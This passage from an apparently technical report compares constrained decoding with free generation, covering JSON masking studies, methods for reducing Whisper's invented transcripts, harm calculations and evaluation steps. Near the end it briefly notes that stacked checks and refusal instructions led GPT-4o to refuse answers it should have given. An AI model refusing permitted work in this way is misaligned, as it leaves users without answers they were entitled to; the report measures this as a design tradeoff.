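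Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic in four formats. Requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking tokens lowered them by 1.6. The request had little or no effect on the scores of three of the four commercial models they tested.

Masking still greatly reduced performance in some cases. GPT-5.4-nano, one of those three models, lost 59.4 points in mathematics when masking enforced XML, another data format, but only 2.7 when the prompt asked for XML without masking. With masking on, it often wrote a placeholder instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues think the model's training in structured output had concentrated on JSON.

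In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues also attributed the loss to the prompt and the output format. When both were held fixed, masking matched or improved the accuracy of the models they tested. They proved that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the rule allows that answer and the model's reasoning stays the same. This follows from the formula for P_masked, because every α_t is at most 1 and dividing by it cannot lower the probability of a valid output.

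The proof is consistent with the distortion in the drug example. If "aspirin" is the right answer, masking raises its probability from 9% to 10%, as the proof requires, but an exact correction would raise it to 91%. The proof also assumes the model has already finished reasoning. If it has to reason inside a JSON field, masking can also change its reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues found larger gains from rules that include knowledge about the answer. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names. It found o, y, a and a but wrote "oya", which a rule requiring exactly four letters corrected to "oyaa". Such rules raised one model's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%, while a rule about format alone left it unchanged. Making models begin their reasoning with a fixed phrase gave mixed results and lowered one model's accuracy on competition problems by 6.6 points.

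### Valid structure with wrong content

Other 2026 studies examined the errors that remain in structurally valid outputs. In a September study, Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs had valid structure without masking, and all of them did with it. Masking often improved the content too, for example by correcting prices that some models had written as text instead of numbers.

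The models' outputs still contained errors of meaning. One task required a web search followed by an email, but the smallest model's output included only the search. This output was valid because the rule required only one action. Another model's output included both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The study included only 14 tasks, too few to show how common such errors are.

Ray (2026) found in *The Constraint Tax* that masking can also make content worse. Across 3,000 outputs per method from three small models, masking raised the share with valid structure from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a separate test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry had valid structure with or without masking, but masking reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the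 errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting.

The format rule required only a valid duration. A source rule that allowed only durations found in the request could have prevented that error, because the model could then have written 180 only if the request contained it.

A format rule can also encourage fabrication by requiring a value where the source has none. If the dose field must contain a number and the record gives no dose, every permitted output is fabricated. The rule therefore needs an option such as "not stated", but models don't always use one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested whether models refrain from calling a software tool when no available tool fits the request. Qwen3-8B refrained in 91.5% of cases and Mistral-7B in 46.0%.

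### Where the experiments differ

Three studies tested closely related Llama models on GSM8K and obtained very different results.

| Study | Model | JSON requested only | JSON requested and enforced | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.5% | 55.2% | −25.3 |
| Reddy and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 80.9% | +4.1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 42.1% | 71.8% | +29.7 |

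Much of the gain in the last row comes from how the answers are scored. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if software can't read it in the requested format, and 41.3% of the outputs without masking were unreadable. About 72% of the readable ones were correct, nearly the same as with masking, so the model may have solved the problems equally well either way. Two common faults were writing an explanation before the JSON and wrapping the JSON in formatting marks, and ordinary software could often recover the answer from either.

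The results of Reddy and colleagues also depend on how answers are scored. With masking, their largest model got 47.6% of MATH500 right. Without masking, it scored 47.0% if the format also had to be valid, but 70.8% if format was ignored. Masking therefore makes little difference by the first measure but lowers accuracy by about 23 points by the second. The first measure is relevant when a developer's software rejects badly formatted answers, and the second when the developer can repair them.

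But scoring explains only part of the results. Lee and colleagues recovered answers from badly formatted outputs where they could and still found only a small average loss. In Ray's calendar test, every output was readable, yet masking caused a large loss. The loss also depends on the model. In the experiment where Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3 points, Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2.

The studies also differ in where the model reasons. In Ray's main test, the enforced format had room only for the answer, while other studies included a field for reasoning or let the model reason first. The placement of reasoning can matter more than masking itself. On the last-letter task, Llama3-8B got 2.0% right when it had to reason inside enforced JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and only the answer was constrained.

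Both sides of the dispute recommend much the same design. Lee and colleagues, who blame the prompt, had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Reddy and colleagues, who blame masking, also recommend starting with a draft. The extra step takes more time and computing power.

These experiments mostly test mathematics and logic, not whether a model adds content to a source. Reddy and colleagues had a language model compare short summaries for faithfulness, and it chose the draft-first versions about 80% of the time, but those summaries answered general questions rather than summarizing a given document. A more relevant test would have a model fill in a form from documents, some of which lack the requested values. The evaluator would use the same prompt with and without masking, recover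 values from badly formatted outputs, and separately count invented values, real values in the wrong field, and missing values.

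## Choosing between a constrained system and a general-purpose generator

A constraint can reduce accuracy and coverage and add development time, so a designer should first find out how well a model does without one. Whisper is a useful test case because researchers have tried several ways to stop it from producing text for silence and noise.

### Reducing Whisper's fabrications without a constraint

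Training a model on silence alone can make it miss speech as well. Zolkepli retrained Whisper large-v3 with 33 different settings, each with and without recordings of synthetic voices saying the phrases Whisper tends to invent. Without these recordings, the version that invented the least text wrote words for only 7.1% of real voice-free clips, down from 99.9%. But it recovered only 29.2% of the phrases when a voice actually said them, down from 69.8%. Adding the recordings reduced invented words in 31 of the 33 comparisons and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best version recovered 82.7%. Its main drawback was in other languages, where the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

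*Calm-Whisper* retrains only three of the 20 attention heads in each decoder layer, after tests that switched heads off linked these three to most of the fabrications. This reduced the share of city noise clips for which Whisper produced any text from 99.97% to 15.51%. Retraining the whole decoder on the same noise stopped almost all of this output but raised the word error rate on speech to 100%. A CTC model without such retraining produced text for 13.52% of the clips. Its training data was different, so the decoder may not be the only reason for the gap, but Whisper needed targeted retraining to get close to that rate.

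Other methods don't change the weights but modify the model's internal activations as it runs. This can work because, as *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports, a simple classifier can distinguish speech from non-speech using Whisper's decoder states, even when Whisper produces confident text for both.

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) use a second network to re-express each encoder vector as a few active features out of several thousand. They identify the features that best predict fabrication and shift 10 to 25 of them away from fabrication during transcription, a technique called steering. In a test on 26,963 recordings without speech, Whisper small wrote text for 72.63% of them before steering and 14.11% with it. The share for large-v3 was 86.88% before steering and 27.33%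 with it.

Steering two layers of large-v3 raised its word error rate from 4.02% to 7.58% on the harder LibriSpeech recordings. On a Chinese collection, the character error rate rose from 10.5% to 66.2%, probably because the second network had not been trained on Chinese speech. Steering only one layer avoided most of the increase in English, with a word error rate of 4.87%, and left fabricated text in 29.03% of recordings.

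*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (September 2026) instead removes part of each vector in one decoder layer. To choose what to remove, it compares noise clips for which Whisper produced text with clips for which it produced none, and finds the directions in which their vectors differ most. If a vector is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is the first coordinate, the projection leaves (0, 4). Removing these directions raises Whisper's estimate that a clip contains no speech, and its usual filter then discards the text.

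The permanent projection reduced the share of noise clips for which Whisper produced text from 31.31% to 2.44%, averaged over three model sizes and three noise collections. A gated version, which applies the projection only when Whisper's output indicates that nobody is probably speaking, reduced it to 3.74%. For large-v3, the permanent projection discarded more than 10% of real speech recordings. The gated version discarded 2.86% of the easier LibriSpeech recordings and 1.40% of the harder ones.

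The table compares the methods on large-v3, using the same city noise clips and the easier LibriSpeech recordings.

| Method | Noise clips with text, before | After | Word error rate on speech, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining three heads | 99.97% | 15.51% | 2.12% | 2.19% |
| Steering one layer | 95.98% | 30.68% | 2.11% | 2.38% |
| Steering two layers | 95.98% | 19.88% | 2.11% | 3.70% |
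| Gated projection | 76.08% | 2.74% | 4.06% | 6.17% |
| Permanent projection | 76.08% | 0.87% | 4.06% | 12.95% |

The starting rates differ because *Calm-Whisper* counts all text, while the other two studies count only text that passes Whisper's filter. Retraining three heads harmed the transcription of English speech the least, and projection removed the most fabrications.

A detector flags transcripts that may contain fabrications but leaves them unchanged. Jasiński and colleagues built one that reads Whisper's decoder states and needs no reference transcript. It caught 66.7% of the fabricated transcripts in their test, and 42% of its alarms were false. The fabrications that all their detectors missed were nearly all single function words such as "was".

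False alarms matter more when fabrications are rare. Going by the reported figures, the detector flags roughly 9% of clean transcripts. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts contained a fabrication, it would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 85 clean ones. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) applies a similar idea to Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, two speech models built on large language models.

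None of these methods limits which strings the decoder can write, but they may be enough if the remaining fabrications do little harm.

### Calculating the harm

A simple way to compare two systems is to add up the expected harm from each:

total harm = visible errors × cost of each + fluent fabrications × cost of each

A visible error is one that a reader can recognize from the output alone, such as a garbled word. Suppose that, per 100 lines of text, a constrained reader makes 8 visible errors and no fabrications, while a general-purpose model makes 3 visible errors and 1 fabrication. If a visible error costs v and a fabrication costs f, the constrained reader is better when

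8v < 3v + f, or f > 5v

The constrained reader is therefore the better choice only if a fabrication does more harm than five visible errors. In general, the break-even point is the number of extra visible errors divided by the number of fabrications avoided. Real constrained systems, such as CTC recognizers, can also produce false but plausible words. If the constrained reader made half a fabrication per 100 lines, it would avoid only half a fabrication, and the break-even point would rise to ten. If readers cannot see where text is missing, the calculation needs a separate term for omissions.

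The fabrication rate is usually the hardest number to measure. One fabrication in a random sample of 100 lines is compatible with a true rate of about 0.03% to 5.4%. If the difference in visible errors stays at five, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 1 to 200. Finding ten fabrications in 1,000 lines would narrow the break-even range to roughly 3 to 10.

### Who notices an error, and when

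The harm an error does depends on whether somebody catches it before acting on it. Suppose an error does 1 unit of harm if a reader corrects it and 20 if a reader acts on it. If readers notice 90% of visible errors, each does 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 units of harm on average. If they notice only 20% of fabrications, each does 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.2 units. The table applies this calculation to the two systems in the example, using invented detection rates.

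| Who checks the output | Visible errors noticed | Fabrications noticed | Harm, constrained reader | Harm, general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 160 | 80 |
| A reader without the source | 90% | 20% | 23.2 | 24.9 |
| A reader who compares every line with the source | 95% | 95% | 15.6 | 7.8 |

A constrained system's visible errors are an advantage mainly when people read the output carefully but rarely check it against the source. The system with fewer errors is better if somebody checks every line against the source, or if nobody reads the output, since a garbled word then does as much harm as an invented one. Software can sometimes do the human reader's job, for example by rejecting a garbled drug name that is not in a dictionary.

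These figures are based on the assumption that an unnoticed fabrication does no more harm than unnoticed garbled text. An invented name in a court record could do far more harm, which would favour the constrained reader in every row.

*Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can usually recognize fabrications within real speech, because the surrounding words still convey the main idea, but may be unable to tell whether a whole passage transcribed over noise is real. A doctor who dictated a note could spot an invented sentence the same day, but a colleague reading it a year later probably could not, especially if the clinic has deleted the recording. Keeping the source and linking each line to it makes later checks possible.

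### The case for a general-purpose model

General-purpose models and other free generators are often more accurate, especially on varied material. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognizers on the same English recordings. In the March 2026 results, the most accurate system had an attention decoder and a word error rate of 5.42%. The best transducer came tenth, with 6.05%, and the best CTC model came 34th, with 7.40%. A more accurate system leaves readers with fewer errors to correct and fewer that can mislead them.

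One general system can also replace several specialized ones. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, released on December 1, 2026, covers more than 50 languages, identifies speakers and can use names or phrases supplied in advance. A chain of separate components has more places to fail. If five each handle 99% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, the chain handles only about 95% correctly.

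General models are also improving quickly. OpenAI reports that its December 2025 transcription model produced about 70% fewer hallucinations in noise and silence than its earlier GPT-4o transcription models. The same reduction in the example would leave 0.3 fabrications per 100 lines and raise the break-even point from 5 to about 17. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) describes a model twice as accurate as its predecessor. A designer who spends a year building a constrained system should therefore compare it with the general models available at the end of that year.

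### The case for a specialized system

A system with low average harm can still make a rare, disastrous error, and a structural guarantee can rule out some of these errors. If its rules are right, a covering grammar for prices cannot turn pounds into euros, even in a sentence unlike anything in the tests. A falling error rate does not guarantee this for the next unusual input. For a bank or a hospital, knowing the worst possible output may matter more than a small improvement in the average.

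Specialized systems are also often small and fast. The leaderboard's best transducer has 0.6 billion parameters and transcribes audio at 3,390 times playback speed, compared with 525 times for the most accurate system. The best CTC model is slightly more accurate than Whisper large-v3 and about 19 times as fast. A small system can run on a clinic's own computers, so confidential recordings can stay on site.

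Some specialized systems cover many languages too. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) offers both CTC and free decoders for more than 1,600 languages. In the leaderboard's test of five European languages, the free version of its largest model had a word error rate of 4.39% and the CTC version 5.84%, but the CTC version ran about seven times as fast.

A specialized system can also be easier to audit. An auditor can read a grammar's rules, inspect a list of allowed phrases, or check where in a recording a CTC model placed a word. An auditor of a general-purpose model mostly has to infer its behavior from samples of its output.

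The case for a constrained system depends on whether the constraint prevents the errors that matter. It is strong for amounts and quotations, where a program can check every character. It is weaker for ordinary transcription, because CTC's limit on output length still allows a short invented phrase. CTC's speed, small size and easier audits may be better reasons to choose it for transcription than the length limit.

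### Combining the two

A speech detector can remove silence and noise before an unconstrained transcriber receives the recording. In the test of the projection method, a detector reduced the average share of noise clips for which large-v3 produced text to 5.24%, compared with 4.09% for the gated projection. The detector discarded no real speech from LibriSpeech, and the word error rate on the easier recordings was 2.67%. On these figures, a designer should try a detector before altering the model's activations. But LibriSpeech consists of clear readings, so the test does not show how a detector handles faint or interrupted speech. Detectors also vary in accuracy, and *Calm-Whisper* reports that Silero, a widely used one, classified only 61% of clips correctly in one noise collection.

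A system can also combine a constrained recognizer with a free one. In *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (Saon, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a CTC model writes a draft, which the system accepts if the CTC model is confident at every frame. Otherwise, a language model that also receives the audio checks the draft. If the language model gives every token a probability above 0.2, the system accepts the draft. If not, the system keeps the tokens before the first one that fails, and the language model writes the rest freely.

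This reduced the average word error rate on eight English test sets to 5.58%, from 5.75% for the language model alone. In one recording, the speaker said "I declare particular interest on this matter". The language model alone changed this to the more fluent "I declare a particular interest in this matter", while the draft's only error was "in" for "on".

Saon and colleagues also tested a fast setting in which nearly all the output came directly from CTC. It ran 4.4 times as fast as the language model alone, and its word error rate was 6.56%, about 0.8 percentage points higher. Both used the same encoder, so this comparison is fairer than most, but it does not separate added words from other errors.

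The last step removes CTC's guarantee because the language model can write anything after the accepted part of the draft. A designer could keep the guarantee by marking the rest of the recording as unclear, but the transcript would be less complete.

A limit on characters per second works with any transcriber. With a limit of 25, a transcriber could still output 50 characters during a two-second pause, enough for "Thanks for watching". The rate of characters per second is also a weak sign of fabrication. When Jasiński and colleagues paired a fabricated transcript with a clean one, the fabricated one had the higher rate only 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The limit therefore helps against runaway loops but not much else, and setting it too low cuts off fast speakers.

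Quotations that software inserts into a model's free text are still guaranteed to match the source, but the model can misdescribe them. Displaying the quotations differently from the model's own text shows readers which parts have that guarantee.

Developers can also combine several learned checks and block an answer if any of them flags it. This catches more fabrications, but the wrong refusals from each check also accumulate. When Hintsanen combined the abstention gate with instructions to refuse, GPT-4o still made the wrong refusal that the instructions had caused.

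| Combination | Guaranteed for every output | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Speech detector, then free transcriber | no text for segments the detector rejects | no text for noise the detector passes |
| CTC draft, then free writing if a check fails | nothing beyond what the free model guarantees | length, order or wording |
| CTC draft, then "unclear" if a check fails | CTC's length bound for the transcribed words | correct words |
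| Free transcriber with a length limit | the limit | any of the wording |
| Quotations inserted into free text | exact wording of the quotations | relevant quotations or accurate text around them |
| Several learned checks on a free model | the checks accepted the answer | support from the source |

### Questions for the designer

The order matters because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

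1. Which error would do the most harm? "A wrong dose" or "an invented witness" is specific enough to test, while "hallucination" is not.
2. Can a program recognize this error exactly, using only the source and the output? If not, a constraint cannot reliably exclude it without also excluding good outputs, and the designer should go to question 5.
3. Do the permitted outputs include a good one for nearly every source? If not, the constraint may still suit part of the output, such as amounts or quotations.
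4. What happens when no permitted output is right? The system needs a way to return nothing or "not stated", and somebody has to handle those cases.
5. Who will read the output, and will they have the source in front of them? The answer helps set the cost of a fabrication relative to a visible error.
6. How many visible errors, fabrications and omissions does each candidate make on the designer's own material? The harm calculation should use the upper limit of each fabrication rate as well as the best estimate.
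7. Would a combination do better than either system alone? If it includes a free fallback, the designer should count it as a free generator.
8. Who will repeat the tests when the model, the software or the kind of source changes?

### Tests before relying on the system

An evaluator can test a structural guarantee by replacing the network's scores with random numbers, running the complete system and checking every output with a separate program. The text will be useless, but it should still obey the rule. If an output breaks the rule, the software has a fault or an unconstrained fallback. The tests should include empty, damaged and very long sources, as well as cases where the search is forced to fail.

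The remaining tests should use the same software and settings as the finished product. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a common program for running models, lacks the thresholds that Whisper's original software uses to reject silence and repeated text. A low fabrication rate measured with the original software may therefore not hold in a product that uses vLLM.

Both systems should then process the same random sample of sources from the intended use, and human reviewers should compare the outputs with the sources. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one line in 1,000 contains a fabrication, they must find none in about 3,000 independently chosen lines. They should report results separately for each language and group of speakers, because steering that slightly worsened English transcripts made Chinese ones nearly useless.

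The evaluator should also measure how often readers notice errors. One way is to have the usual readers review outputs under normal time pressure, with known garbles and fabrications included, and count how many of each they catch. These rates can replace the invented ones in the harm calculation.

The chosen system can run alongside the existing process for a few weeks before anyone acts on its output alone. After release, staff should keep comparing a random sample of its outputs with the sources, because users will mainly report the errors they can see.
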